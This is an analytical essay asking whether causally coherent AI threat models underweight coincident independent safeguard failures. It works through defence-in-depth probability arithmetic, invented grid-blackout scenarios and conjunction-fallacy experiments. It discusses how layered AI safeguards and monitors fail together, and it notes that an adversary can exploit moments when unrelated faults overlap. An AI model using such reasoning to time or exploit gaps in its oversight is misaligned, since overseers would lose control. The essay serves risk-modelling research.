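# Do causally coherent AI risk stories neglect coincident independent failures?

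## The question, and the probability it turns on

People who study catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence (AI) usually describe it through threat models, which are step-by-step accounts of how a particular harm could come about. These accounts tend to be causally coherent, meaning that each event helps to bring about the next. Some catastrophes might instead occur because several unrelated safeguards happened to be down at the same moment, and researchers who prefer coherent accounts might give that possibility too little weight. On the opposing view, safeguards that fail together mostly do so because of a common cause, so researchers who write coherent stories are studying the right risks.

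Two invented accidents show the difference. In both, an AI agent operates switches in a regional power grid, and four safeguards are there to stop a bad command from causing a blackout. (A safeguard is any measure intended to prevent or stop a harm, such as a training method, a test, a monitor, a human check or a law.) Developers have trained the agent to avoid dangerous commands, a simulator tests each command before it goes live, a monitor blocks commands that look abnormal, and an engineer must approve any that remain.

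In one accident, the company is racing a competitor to launch. Managers cut the safety training short, run the simulator on its crudest setting, make the monitor less strict so that it stops interrupting demonstrations, and give the engineer ten seconds per command. The agent orders the wrong substation to shut down, and the region loses power.

In the other accident, nobody is in a hurry, and the failures are unrelated. The training data has a mislabelled entry for one old type of transformer, and the simulator uses an outdated map. A full disk crashed the monitor a week earlier, and nobody noticed. The engineer reads the wrong browser tab. The agent gives the same order, and the result is the same.

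In the launch race, several safeguards failed for one shared reason, which is called a common-cause failure. The full-disk accident consists of coincident independent failures. Failures are independent when knowing that one has happened does not change the probability of the others. They coincide when all of them are present at the same time, even if they began at different times, so that nothing stops the harm. The crashed monitor was a latent failure, a fault that goes unnoticed until someone needs the failed part. The longer such a fault lasts, the more likely it is to overlap with others. Correlated failures is a broader term for failures that occur together more often than they would if they were independent, whatever the reason.

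Both accidents defeat defence in depth, the practice of using several safeguards so that one can fail without disaster. AI companies openly rely on it. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* describes layers of defence that would all have to fail for a safety incident to occur. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a review by an international group of experts, suggests "multiple independent and overlapping layers", and how well such layers protect depends heavily on whether they are independent.

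### Why threat models are stories

Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, defines a threat model as a systematic assessment of particular mechanisms by which AI might lead to catastrophe. A mechanism has parts that act on one another, so describing one already means telling a story of sorts. Such stories also have a practical use. In *The Importance of Threat Models for AI Alignment*, Shah splits a threat model into a development model of how people come to build a very powerful AI system and a risk model of how that system leads to existential catastrophe. Shah values the risk model because it helps people find solutions. Shah could list remedies for an AI that maximises a fixed goal, such as milder optimisation, but the slide on neural networks with no risk model attached lists none.

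Researchers who quantify AI risk also begin with a story. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, define a risk scenario as a "logically ordered chain of events" from a single hazard to a concrete harm. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) gives a very similar definition in its glossary. Touzet and colleagues argue that meaningful probabilistic analysis requires a coherent scenario, because the probability of each step depends on the steps before it.

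Neither definition rules out coincidence. Touzet and colleagues want a scenario to mark each point where a barrier may succeed or fail, and barriers can fail for unrelated reasons. Still, a launch race fits easily into a chain that starts from one hazard, while an unrelated failure such as a full disk has no obvious place in it. Probability estimates could correct for this, but few exist. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports that most analysis of catastrophic AI risk is still qualitative, that analysts have few methods for assigning probabilities to scenarios, and that they typically handle uncertainty through narrative. Readers therefore have little besides the narrative to judge a scenario by.

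### How likely is it that everything fails?

Both blackouts need several things to be true at once, so both fall under what psychologists call the conjunction rule. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, call it perhaps the simplest and most basic qualitative law of probability: two events together cannot be more probable than either one alone. Every occasion on which both happen is also an occasion on which each happens. (To judge the pair more probable than one of its members is the conjunction fallacy.)

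The rule gives only a ceiling. If each of the four safeguards fails on 5% of occasions, all four cannot fail together on more than 5% of them. The actual figure comes from multiplying:

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A)

When A and B are independent, learning that A has happened changes nothing about B, so the last term is simply P(B). This is the product rule for independent events. With four independent safeguards, the chance that all fail is

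0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.00000625,

or about 6 in a million.

Now suppose that a shared condition, such as a launch race, holds on 1% of occasions and disables all four safeguards whenever it does. Suppose too that each safeguard still fails 5% of the time overall. Then each must fail on about 4.04% of the remaining occasions, since 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.0404 is 0.05. The chance that all four fail is

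0.01 + 0.99 × 0.0404⁴ ≈ 0.010003,

or about 1 in 100. That is 1,600 times the figure for independent safeguards. An inspector who tested each safeguard separately would measure a 5% failure rate in both cases and could not tell them apart. Chance overlap does still occur in the second case, but it accounts for only about one joint failure in 3,800.

Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, apply the same arithmetic to the two extreme cases. Ten safety techniques that each fail 10% of the time will all fail together once in ten billion times if they are independent, and once in ten if they are perfectly correlated. Dung and Mai suspect that many current techniques share weak points. On these numbers, the launch race deserves nearly all the attention, and leaving out the full disk seems reasonable.

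### What pulls the other way

Six in a million is a rate per occasion, and a widely used AI system has many occasions. A million a year would yield about six independent coincidences a year. Statisticians call this the law of truly large numbers. MathWorld's *Law of Truly Large Numbers* credits Persi Diaconis and Frederick Mosteller with the principle that in a large enough sample any outrageous thing is likely to happen.

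The figure of six is an average, and it doesn't show how the coincidences are spread over time. If each safeguard fails afresh on each occasion, as when a tired engineer misreads a screen, nearly every year has a few coincidences. Latent failures last longer. Suppose each safeguard breaks about once a year and stays broken for 18 days, which is still 5% of the time. All four would then be broken at once only about once in 2,000 years, but about 12,500 of the yearly million occasions would fall within that overlap. The long-run average is the same, but for a harm that can happen only once, a few chances every year is a very different risk from thousands of chances within one week every 2,000 years.

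The number of routes to disaster also matters. The Effective Altruism Forum entry *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* distinguishes models in which a disaster requires several conditions together from those in which any one is enough, and says real disasters can mix the two. A hundred different routes to a blackout, each with its own four independent safeguards, would bring the total probability to about 1 in 1,600. If a company had twenty independent safeguards, each failing 5% of the time, and any four failures were enough to let the harm through, there would be 4,845 possible sets of four. At least four safeguards would be down on about 1.6% of occasions, which is more than the launch race contributed. Real safeguards are hardly this interchangeable, but the example shows how much a calculation can miss by considering only one set of four.

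Weak safeguards make the largest difference. In Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, humanity survives powerful AI if any one of four layers holds: a scientific barrier to building it, a ban on the research, AI goals that leave humanity alone, or reliable detection and shutdown of dangerous systems. If each layer has a 10% chance of failing once the earlier ones have failed, destruction has a chance of 1 in 10,000. At 50% the chance is 6.25%, and at 90% it is about 66%. Because Cappelen and colleagues use conditional chances, their multiplication does not assume that the layers are independent. The products come out the same when the layers are independent, which allows a comparison with the opposite extreme:

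| Each of four safeguards fails | All fail, if independent | All fail, if perfectly correlated | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6 in a million | 5% | 8,000 |
| 10% | 1 in 10,000 | 10% | 1,000 |
| 50% | 6.25% | 50% | 8 |
| 90% | 66% | 90% | 1.4 |

The probability that strong safeguards all fail at once depends almost entirely on whether they share a weakness. Weak safeguards are dangerous even if they fail independently, because they can easily all fail by coincidence, and a shared cause can add little to that probability.

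The independence of failures offers less protection against an intelligent attacker. When the online magazine Foom covered Dung and Mai's work, a commenter objected that correlations between failures hardly matter against an adversary who can make otherwise unrelated failures happen together. The article's author accepted the criticism. Touzet and colleagues make a related point about phishing, where the attacker learns from a hundred failed attempts how to design the next one. An attacker who looks for the moment when four unrelated faults overlap makes it far more likely that somebody will exploit the overlap, even though the faults remain independent. Adding an attacker also makes the story more coherent by giving it a protagonist.

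### Three kinds of underweighting

The claim that researchers underweight coincidences can mean that they leave them out, rate them below equally probable causally linked stories, or rate them below their true probability.

Each requires different evidence. Anyone can find an omission by reading the threat model, without knowing any probabilities. Showing that someone ranks the full-disk accident too low relative to the launch race requires knowing that the two are equally probable, which is much easier to arrange in an experiment than in a forecast about AI. Showing that someone's estimate is too low in absolute terms requires a measured failure rate, or at least a defensible calculation.

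People can make one of these errors without the others. In the worked example, where the launch race holds 1% of the time, a modeller who ignores the full disk leaves out a cause but misses only one joint failure in 3,800. A forecaster who gives both accidents a chance of 1 in 1,000 treats them evenly but still overestimates the chance that they coincide. Omission can also be deliberate. Bales compares the work to NASA engineers looking for failures plausible enough to deserve attention, and does not try to outline the most probable future. A scenario missing from such work may be one the author considers quite likely but leaves to somebody else.

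### What the claim needs

The full claim, that a taste for coherent stories leads AI researchers to neglect coincident failures, holds only if four things are true:

1. People judge an account more probable when its events are causally linked.
2. They leave unlinked coincidences out, or rate them low.
3. People who write AI threat models do this too.
4. The probability they neglect is large enough to matter.

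Evidence that coherence makes a story seem more likely doesn't show that people neglect coincident independent failures. The LessWrong post *Conjunction Fallacy* warns that extra details can make a futurist's prediction seem more plausible while making it less probable. Someone could make that mistake, overestimate the probability of the launch race, and still estimate the probability of the full disk about right.

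People are sometimes right to doubt that a coincidence is just chance. According to *Coincidence Judgment in Causal Reasoning*, a psychology paper, a sense of coincidence signals that an unknown causal mechanism may be operating. In the worked example, someone who found all four safeguards down and guessed that a shared condition was to blame would be right more than 999 times in 1,000. If the safeguards were independent, the same guess would always be wrong. So whether this habit is a bias depends on how often real safeguards fail for shared reasons, which experiments on human judgement cannot establish.

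Reading published threat models can partly show whether AI threat modellers neglect coincidences. For each model, a reader can list the safeguards that must fail before the harm occurs, then note whether the text gives a shared reason for the failures, separate reasons, or none. The launch race is a shared reason, and so is a cascade in which one failure causes the next. The mislabelled entry, the old map, the full disk and the wrong tab are separate reasons. An attacker counts as a shared reason if they disable all four safeguards, but not if they find them already broken. If an author writes only that oversight fails, the entry is "none", which shows neither neglect of coincidence nor attention to it. This classification is the survey's own interpretation, not the modellers', and another reader could sort some cases differently.

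## The 1983 experiments on causally linked events

The claim about AI researchers first needs evidence that people judge an account more probable when its events are causally linked. The best-known evidence comes from Tversky and Kahneman's 1983 paper on the conjunction rule, although the paper's most famous problem does not involve causes. It describes an imaginary woman, Linda, who is 31, single, outspoken and very bright, and who cared deeply about discrimination and social justice as a philosophy student. Tversky and Kahneman asked 142 undergraduates whether it was more probable that Linda is a bank teller or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. 85% chose the second option, even though every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller.

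The students chose the longer statement because feminism suits Linda, not because feminism leads anyone to work in a bank. When the experimenters dropped the description and called her only a 31-year-old woman, almost everyone obeyed the conjunction rule. The experimenters attributed the students' choice to judging probability by resemblance, which they called the representativeness heuristic. So the Linda problem is good evidence that a fitting detail makes a description more believable, but it doesn't test whether people find two events more probable because one would help cause the other.

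### One man or two

To test the effect of causal links, Tversky and Kahneman wrote a problem about a health survey of adult men in British Columbia. They told 115 students that one of the men, Mr F., had been picked at random, and asked whether it was more probable that he has had one or more heart attacks, or that he has had one or more heart attacks and is over 55. This problem had no personality sketch for the statements to match, yet 58% of the students chose the longer statement.

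The students might have been averaging the two probabilities. Being over 55 is more common than having had a heart attack, so averaging gives a higher figure than for a heart attack alone, without any thought about causes. To rule this out, the experimenters kept both facts but assigned them to different men. Another group of students read that Mr F. and Mr G. were unrelated and had both been picked from the list by chance. The longer statement now combined Mr F.'s heart attacks with Mr G.'s being over 55. The share who made the error fell to 29% of 90 students.

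Mr G. is as likely to be over 55 as Mr F. is, so anyone who averages should answer both versions the same way. The versions differ in that Mr G.'s age has no bearing on Mr F.'s heart, so the extra errors must come from the link between age and heart attacks. The paper sensibly calls this link "causal (or correlational)", because the students may have thought of age as a cause of heart attacks or only as something that goes with them.

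A problem about a student runner gives more direct evidence against averaging. Of 96 Stanford undergraduates, 48% thought the runner was more likely to finish both the second half-mile in under 1:55 and the whole mile in under four minutes than to achieve either time considered by itself. Averaging can't explain this result, because an average can't be higher than both of the numbers that go into it.

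The survey experiment has a limitation that matters for AI risk. It kept the separate probabilities of the two statements the same, but not the probability that both are true. Suppose 10% of the men have had a heart attack, 30% are over 55, and 8% are both. Then the chance that Mr F. has had a heart attack and is over 55 is 8%, while the chance that Mr F. has had one and Mr G. is over 55 is 10% × 30%, or 3%. People are therefore right to rate the linked pair as more likely than the unlinked pair. They are wrong only when they rate the linked pair as more likely than the heart attack alone, which has a 10% chance.

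So the fall from 58% to 29% doesn't show that people judge a coincidence less likely than an equally probable linked story. The percentages also give only the share of people who made an error, so they don't show how large the errors were.

Adding a motive had much the same effect as adding a cause. In another problem, students read about a Mr P., a secretive importer with a smuggling conviction, and ranked the possible findings of a police investigation by likelihood. Half of the 171 students saw a list that included "killed one of his employees", while the others saw a list that said he did so to stop the employee talking to the police. Only 23% of the first group ranked the killing as more likely than Mr P. being a drug addict, compared with 50% of the second group, even though the second version excluded any other reason he might have had for the killing. From several problems of this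 type, Tversky and Kahneman concluded that adding a motive tends to raise an event's judged probability when the motive is reasonable, fairly likely in itself, and not the first that comes to mind.

### Forecasts with a cause added

The experiments closest to threat modelling asked for forecasts. In April 1982, 245 students estimated the chances of various events in 1983. Half judged an outcome alone, and the other half judged the same outcome together with a possible cause. That July, Tversky and Kahneman gave similar questions to 115 participants at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. Most were professional analysts, and many used scenarios in their work. The figures below are geometric means, which limit the effect of a few very high answers.

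| Who judged | Outcome in 1983 | Added event | Outcome alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | A flood in North America drowns over 1,000 people | An earthquake in California causes it | 2.2% | 3.1% |
| Forecasters | The US and the Soviet Union suspend all diplomatic relations | Russia invades Poland | 0.14% | 0.47% |
| Forecasters | US oil consumption falls by 30% | Oil prices rise dramatically | 0.22% | 0.36% |

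In each case the more detailed outcome got the higher estimate, and the professionals were no less prone to this error than the students. The estimate for the diplomatic break was more than three times as high when the scenario was included. Each forecaster saw only one version, so the contradiction is between the groups' estimates rather than within any one person's.

These results don't isolate the causal link as the Mr G. problem does, because no group judged the diplomatic break together with an unrelated event. They also leave open which estimate was wrong. People who read about Poland may have overrated the danger, or those who did not may have failed to think of a likely way for relations to collapse. The paper describes the earthquake as a reminder of how a great flood could happen, which suggests that the gap arose at least partly because the lower estimate was too low. The oil result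 fits this too. The effect was smaller there, and the paper suggests this may be because a steep fall in consumption already makes people think of a price rise, whether or not the question mentions one.

Tversky and Kahneman accept that scenarios can stimulate the imagination and show that an outcome is feasible. They object to using them as the main tool for judging probability, partly because a detailed chain of linked events can seem more probable than some of those events alone. A lawyer who guesses at a motive may strengthen the case by making it more coherent, although each added guess can only lower the account's probability.

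They also warn that scenarios favour an outcome that needs a series of likely steps over an equally probable one that can come about in many unlikely ways. Their example is a careful plan, which can succeed in one way and fail in many. If a plan has ten independent steps and each works 93% of the time, the whole plan works 48% of the time. Failure is slightly more likely, but to imagine it someone has to choose among mishaps that each have a 7% chance, whereas imagining success means picturing ten steps that will each probably work. Anyone writing a scenario about unrelated faults has the same difficulty. In the imagined blackout, a full disk crashed the monitor, but a great many other faults could have done so, and the writer had to pick one.

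### How well the effect of a link has held up

Later experiments on causal links conflict with the 1983 results. In *The Conjunction fallacy*, Thüring and Jungermann (1990) gave 120 people short texts that each described two diseases. The texts varied in how probable each disease was and whether the two were causally related. The causal relation affected neither the judged probability that a person had both diseases nor the number of conjunction fallacies. The separate probabilities did have an effect, with the most errors when one disease was likely and the other unlikely.

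Crisp-Bright and Feeney (2009), in *Causal conjunction fallacies*, varied the strength of the link between events. In their first experiment, people made more errors about strongly linked events than about weakly linked ones, and the fewest about unrelated ones. We would expect this pattern if the link itself produces errors. It could also explain the earlier null result, since any effect may have been too small to notice if readers found the links between the diseases weak.

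In their second experiment, Crisp-Bright and Feeney had participants hold information in memory while they made their judgments. This increased errors about strongly linked events but not about weakly linked ones. They suggest that a strong link produces a strong intuitive answer, which people need spare mental resources to suppress. A researcher who spends months on a threat model has more time to suppress that answer than a student filling in a questionnaire, but the analysts in Istanbul had years of practice and still gave the scenario the higher figure.

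Another result appears at first to contradict the survey experiment. *Explaining High Conjunction Fallacy Rates* (Costello and Watts, 2016) describes a study by Gavanski and Roskos-Ewoldsen that combined facts about Linda with facts about Bill, a dull accountant from another of the 1983 problems. One combined statement was that Linda is active in the feminist movement and Bill plays jazz for a hobby. People made just as many errors about these mixed statements as about statements concerning one person, whereas in the survey experiment, moving a fact from Mr F. to Mr G. had halved the errors.

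The two results are compatible. Being over 55 makes a heart attack more likely, so dividing the facts between two men removes a real connection. Being a feminist doesn't make Linda more likely to be a bank teller, so there was no such connection to remove. The mixed statements show that people can overrate a combination of unrelated facts, as long as one of them seems likely enough.

### Whether people are really making a mistake

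Some critics think that participants understood the question differently from the experimenters. People usually try to be informative in conversation, so someone who sees "heart attack" listed beside "heart attack and over 55" may take the shorter statement to mean a heart attack at 55 or under. This objection is damaging to the survey experiment because that reading would produce many apparent errors about one man and few about two, even if nobody reasoned badly. On the invented figures, 2% of the men have had a heart attack and are 55 or under, and 8% have had one and are over 55, so a student who read the statement that way would be right to choose the longer one. In the version with two men, the same reading gives 7% for the shorter statement and 3% for the longer, so the student would be right to choose the shorter one.

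The conversational reading probably doesn't explain all of these errors. Each forecaster saw only one version of each question, so a longer statement couldn't have changed how they read the shorter one. Tversky and Kahneman also asked 147 students what percentage of the surveyed men had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one. That wording leaves little room for the conversational reading, yet 65% of the students gave a higher figure for the second question. The students who made this error weren't simply answering the easier question of what percentage of men over 55 had had a heart attack. Another group who were asked that question gave an average of 59%, compared with an average of 45% from these students for men with both attributes.

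The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer has objected to the word "probable", which can mean plausible or believable in everyday use. He has also argued that people reason much better about frequencies than about the probability of a single event. The 1983 paper contains some of the best evidence for this. When people were asked how many of 100 men had had heart attacks, and how many were over 55 and had had one, errors fell from 65% to 25%. They fell to 11% among students who also had to estimate how many of the men were over 55. So most people can apply the conjunction rule when they picture the individual cases.

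Even so, the word "probable" can't fully explain the error, because people also made it in a bet that didn't mention probability. Tversky and Kahneman offered students $25 if the colour sequence they chose came up in rolls of a die with four green faces and two red ones. One option was red, green, red, red, red. Another added a green at the front, so it could win only when the shorter sequence also won. Of the 125 students who played for real money, 65% preferred the longer sequence, probably because it had a more typical share of green.

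Frequencies also help only when there are cases to count. A company can ask how often its monitor fails in a million commands. It is much harder to imagine 100 histories of AI development and count those that end badly, and most threat models include no numbers.

### Noise, fit and evidence

Costello and Watts offer an explanation without any special attraction to stories. They assume that people estimate a probability by recalling cases from memory and counting those that match, and that they misjudge a small fraction of the cases at random. Call the true probability P and the chance of misjudging a case d. People correctly count a share 1 − d of the matching cases, and wrongly count a share d of the others, so their average estimate is

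(1 − d) × P + d × (1 − P) = (1 − 2d) × P + d.

Because a rare event has far more non-matching cases than matching ones, these slips raise its estimate. Costello and Watts add that a combination of two facts is harder to check than one fact, so people misjudge it more often. When they fitted their formula to data from another study, the best values were a 5% chance of misjudging single facts and 9% for combinations. Applied to the invented survey figures, those values give the following results:

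| Statement | True probability | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Mr F. has had a heart attack | 10% | 14% |
| Mr F. has had a heart attack and is over 55 | 8% | 15.6% |
| Mr F. has had a heart attack and Mr G. is over 55 | 3% | 11.5% |

Individual answers scatter around these averages, so more than half of people would rate the linked facts as more probable than a heart attack alone, and fewer than half would rate the unlinked facts that way. This is roughly what happened in 1983. On this account, people respond to a link because it actually makes the combination more probable. Relative to the true probabilities, people also overestimate the unlinked facts the most of the three, by a factor of almost four, compared with about two for the linked facts.

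Nilsson, Rieskamp and Jenny (2013), in *Exploring the Overestimation of Conjunctive Probabilities*, found evidence against random slips as the main cause of conjunction errors. Their participants estimated the chance of drawing particular marbles from two boxes, and those whose answers varied most from one occasion to the next made no more conjunction errors than the rest. In a second experiment, six of the 20 people who could see their own estimates for each box made the error more than 90% of the time. These six were also the most consistent, so they seem to have been following a rule. For many participants, a weighted average that gave four-fifths of the weight to the lower probability and one-fifth to the higher fitted better than multiplication.

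Philosophers have suggested that people may be correctly answering a different question. They might be judging how well the events fit together (coherence) or how strongly the evidence supports a statement (confirmation). For example, Linda's description supports the idea that she is a feminist, even though it remains unlikely that she is a feminist bank teller. Trpin and Hartmann, in *Explaining the Conjunction Fallacy*, accept that such accounts can make sense of the error, but argue that both have counter-intuitive consequences in situations that nobody has yet tested. Schupbach (2012) tested confirmation accounts and found cases that met all their conditions but in which people did not tend to commit the fallacy. Researchers are still studying whether coherence makes the fallacy more likely, most recently in *Coherence and the Conjunction Fallacy* (2025).

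For AI risk, how people use their answers matters more than whether they deserve blame for the error. A forecaster who is asked how probable a scenario is, but reports how coherent it is, will give a coherent scenario too high a probability even if they judge its coherence perfectly.

### Whether people underrate coincidences

None of this shows that people give coincidences too little probability. Even with two unrelated men, 29% of students rated the combination as more probable than one of its parts, which it can never be. *On the subjective probability of compound events* (Bar-Hillel, 1973) reports similar evidence from people choosing between a gamble on a single event and a gamble on a series of events. Their choices suggested that they judge the probability of a series to be too close to the probabilities of its parts, and so overestimate the chance that all the events will happen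 and underestimate the chance that at least one will.

*Judging Unlikely Conjunctions* (Fischhoff, 1985) cites a result from Bar-Hillel in which people estimated a 15% chance that three events, each with a 25% chance, would all happen. If the events are independent, the true figure is 1.6%. In his own experiments, Fischhoff showed people three dials and asked how likely it was that all three spinning pointers would stop in the black. Across his studies, average estimates were about twice the true value for moderate probabilities and 10 to 100 times too high for very small ones.

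One of Fischhoff's conditions resembles the full-disk accident. He asked 43 people to invent events from unrelated areas of life, so that any combination would seem coincidental. Each event had to have a set probability, such as a weather event with a 5% chance. People then judged how likely three of these events were to happen together. In 42% of their judgements, they still rated the combination as more likely than its least likely event. In another condition, the dials stood for a chain of events in which a waste site leaks, someone is exposed, and that person falls ill. The estimates were fairly similar to those for dials with no story attached, so a causal chain seems to have made little difference when people could see the separate probabilities.

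In *The Subjective Probability of Conjunctions* (1981), Beyth-Marom compared events with and without causal links and found overestimation in every situation. Nilsson and colleagues also found overestimation in their marble experiments, even though the draws were independent and participants had learned the proportions by watching. Estimates in the first experiment were on average 17 to 18 percentage points too high. In the second, letting participants see their own estimates for each box reduced the excess from about 20 points to 8.

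Recent studies suggest that errors about stories and errors about chance have partly different causes. Marshall and Meins (2026), in *Probability errors in adults' and children's decision-making*, compared judgements about people's characters with judgements about a game in which players draw poker chips. A single player wins by drawing a blue chip, while a team of two wins only if both members draw one. Adults who made more errors in one task tended to make more in the other. But when they had adults think aloud, errors about characters fell and errors about chips did not. Careful thought may help people resist a description that fits without helping them combine independent chances.

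In the blackout example, this kind of mistake would exaggerate the chance that all four safeguards fail by coincidence. Someone who averages the four 5% failure rates instead of multiplying them gets 5%, which would be correct only if the safeguards always failed together.

People tend to err in the opposite direction, by guessing too low, when they judge the chance that some coincidence or other will happen. When Fischhoff asked about 12 separate dials, participants put the chance that at least one pointer would stop in the black at 67% on average, although their own estimates for the individual dials implied 99.6%. The two errors can offset each other. In the waste-site version, the true chance that at least one of 12 three-part combinations would occur was about 46%. People who mostly obeyed the conjunction rule put it at 45%, and those who mostly broke it put it at 67%. That result may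 not hold for hundreds of routes that each have a chance of a few in a million, but it doesn't support the idea that people rate coincidences below their true probability.

In all these experiments, the researchers supplied the coincidence, so the students did not have to think of Mr G. themselves. Someone writing a threat model has to think of the full disk before judging how likely it is. The flood forecasts suggest how much this can matter. People who read only about a flood gave it a lower chance than those who also read about an earthquake, even though earthquakes in California are well known. People may likewise underrate coincident failures that nobody mentions, even if they would overrate them once mentioned. But the earthquake was a cause of the flood, so linked routes to disaster can go unnoticed too, and the forecasts don't show that unlinked ones go unnoticed more often.

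## The alien disease experiments: one cause or two

The 1983 experiments did not compare a coincidence with an equally probable story about linked events. Lombrozo's *Simplicity and probability in causal explanation* (2007) came much closer with a medical puzzle about aliens. Participants play a doctor on the planet Zorg, whose patient, Treda, has sore minttels and purple spots. Tritchet's syndrome always causes both symptoms. Morad's disease always causes sore minttels but never spots, and a Humel infection always causes spots but never sore minttels. The puzzle mentions no other causes, so Treda must have either Tritchet's syndrome or the other two diseases together. Participants choose the most satisfying explanation.

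### Four experiments on one patient

In the first experiment, some of the 48 students saw the puzzle without information about how common the diseases were. Of these, 96% chose the single disease. This is sensible because, if all three diseases are about equally rare, having one is more likely than having two. Of the students who chose the single disease, 39% gave a reason of this kind.

The second experiment tested whether the preference went further than the probabilities justified. Lombrozo told 144 participants how many of Zorg's 750 aliens had each disease, using eight different sets of numbers. In one set, 50 aliens had Tritchet's syndrome, 250 had Morad's disease and 220 had a Humel infection. If Morad's and Humel are independent, the share of aliens with both is

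250/750 × 220/750 ≈ 9.8%,

or about 73 aliens. The pair is therefore about one and a half times as probable as Tritchet's syndrome, yet 61% of participants chose Tritchet's. The error is larger if they took that answer to mean Tritchet's and nothing else. Only about 24 aliens would have Tritchet's alone, compared with 68 who have just the other two diseases.

The table gives the share of people who chose the single disease in this experiment and in the third, which used pictures of aliens instead of written numbers. The second column shows what the share would be if people chose each explanation in proportion to its probability, so that a third of them chose an explanation with a one-third chance of being right.

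| Probability of the pair, relative to the single disease | If choices matched the probabilities | Written numbers | Pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-fifteenth | 94% | 94% | 96% |
| 1.1 times | 47% | 89% | 59% |
| 1.5 times | 40% | 61% | not tested |
| 2 times | 33% | 67% | 56% |
| 10 times | 9% | 39% | 41% |

When the pair was twice as probable, two-thirds of the people who read written numbers chose the single disease. We would expect that share if the single disease were twice as probable as the pair, so their answers amounted to a fourfold shift in the odds toward the single disease. Across all eight conditions, Lombrozo also estimated a factor of four, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.3 to 6. This estimate describes the group and may not fit any individual. Each person answered only once, so some may have ignored the numbers while others followed them exactly.

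Poor arithmetic doesn't explain the result. On a separate problem, 69% of participants correctly calculated the probability of two events occurring together, but they were hardly more likely than the others to choose the pair of diseases.

In the third experiment, 108 students watched screens of aliens testing positive or negative for each disease, diagnosed Treda, and then estimated how common each disease was. The preference was weaker, at about two to one. In the condition where the pair was twice as probable, students who had chosen the single disease remembered it as affecting 19% of aliens, while those who had chosen the pair remembered 8%. The true figure was about 7%. The two groups' estimates for the other diseases didn't differ reliably.

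Committing to an explanation seems to change what people remember of the evidence. These students might instead have chosen the single disease because they already misremembered it as common, so Pacer and Lombrozo, in *Ockham's Razor Cuts to the Root*, had some people estimate the frequencies before diagnosing the patient. When the evidence did not favour the simpler explanation, people who chose it misremembered the frequencies more if they had diagnosed first.

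The fourth experiment returned to the condition with 250 and 220 aliens. One group also read that about 73 aliens had both diseases, and only 17% of them chose Tritchet's. Another group did not get that number and was asked for the most likely explanation instead of the most satisfying one. Of these, 46% chose Tritchet's, which is not significantly below the original 61%. So the preference disappeared when people knew how often the two diseases occurred together, and the word "satisfying" was not mainly responsible for it. An AI company that had measured how often its safeguards fail together could probably avoid this bias too, but one that knew only their separate failure rates would be open to the same bias as the people who chose Tritchet's.

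### A shared cause against a coincidence

These experiments are the closest laboratory measure of a bias against coincident independent causes, because they fix the probability of each explanation. In the survey about Mr F. and Mr G., people were partly right to favour the linked facts, which were more likely to occur together. In the Zorg experiments, 89% of people given written numbers and 59% of those given pictures chose the single disease even when the pair of diseases was slightly more probable.

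One of Pacer and Lombrozo's puzzles resembles the two blackouts even more closely. The symptoms appear only if an alien has both Morad's disease and Tritchet's disease, just as a blackout happens only if every safeguard fails. An alien can develop the two diseases independently, or a third disease, Hummel's, can cause both. Among participants given no frequencies, 83% chose the explanation that included Hummel's. Other participants first saw a sample of 120 aliens, in which 36 had the two diseases without Hummel's and 18 had them because of it. Although the coincidence was twice as common, 69% of this group chose the shared cause.

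The account with Hummel's contains three diseases and the coincidence only two, so people were not simply choosing the explanation with fewer diseases. They did not favour extra causes in general either, since only 44% included Hummel's when it caused one other disease, which produced both symptoms. Pacer and Lombrozo conclude that people judge simplicity by counting the causes an explanation leaves unexplained. By that measure the launch race is simple however many steps it has, because everything follows from the race, while the full-disk accident has four unexplained causes.

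The preference also depended on how strongly Hummel's led to the other diseases. In the weakest condition, 46% of aliens with Hummel's had both other diseases, compared with 44% of aliens without it, so Hummel's made almost no difference. About 53% of participants still chose Hummel's, although only a third of the aliens with both other diseases had it. Pacer and Lombrozo excluded around half of the people they recruited for failing reading checks, but the main results held under looser exclusion rules.

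How much a fourfold bias matters depends on the true odds. If a shared cause and a coincidence are equally likely, someone with this bias would give the coincidence a 20% chance instead of 50%. In the worked blackout example, chance accounts for one joint failure in 3,800. The same person would estimate about one in 15,000, but would be right to concentrate on the launch race at either figure.

### When more causes seem better

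Treda's diseases always produce their symptoms, which is rarely true of real causes. *Simplicity and Complexity Preferences in Causal Explanation* (Johnson, Valenti and Keil, 2019) argues that people use two opposing rules of thumb. They treat a simple explanation as more probable before seeing the evidence, but expect a complex one to fit the evidence better. When asked which of two elves was more likely to develop a pair of symptoms, participants tended to pick the elf with two diseases over the elf with one.

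The second rule should matter more when causes are unreliable, and the results fit this. On a scale from −5 (one cause) to 5 (two causes), the average answer was −3.8 when diseases always produced their symptoms and about −2.5 when they did so less reliably. People also leaned less towards a single cause for social events, such as a volleyball team's good teamwork, than for physical ones, with manufactured objects in between. The bias may therefore be weaker for an accident at an AI company, which involves both machines and people, than on Zorg, but people still preferred a single cause in every category.

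Some experiments have found the opposite preference, though their tasks are usually quite different from the alien puzzle. In *Inside Ockham's Razor*, Vrantsidis and Lombrozo cite 2017 work by Zemla and colleagues in which people preferred explanations with more causes.

Their own experiments, with 982 participants, suggest that people prefer simple explanations partly because they tend to ignore the causes that an explanation says are absent. In one puzzle, an antique clock runs slow and skips hours. Misplaced spring-plugs would cause both problems, while worn gears would make it run slow and a winding malfunction would make it skip hours. If each fault is independent and affects 20% of clocks, the chance that a clock has only the misplaced plugs is 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 12.8%. The chance that it has only the other two faults is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.8, or 3.2%, so the single cause is four times as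 probable.

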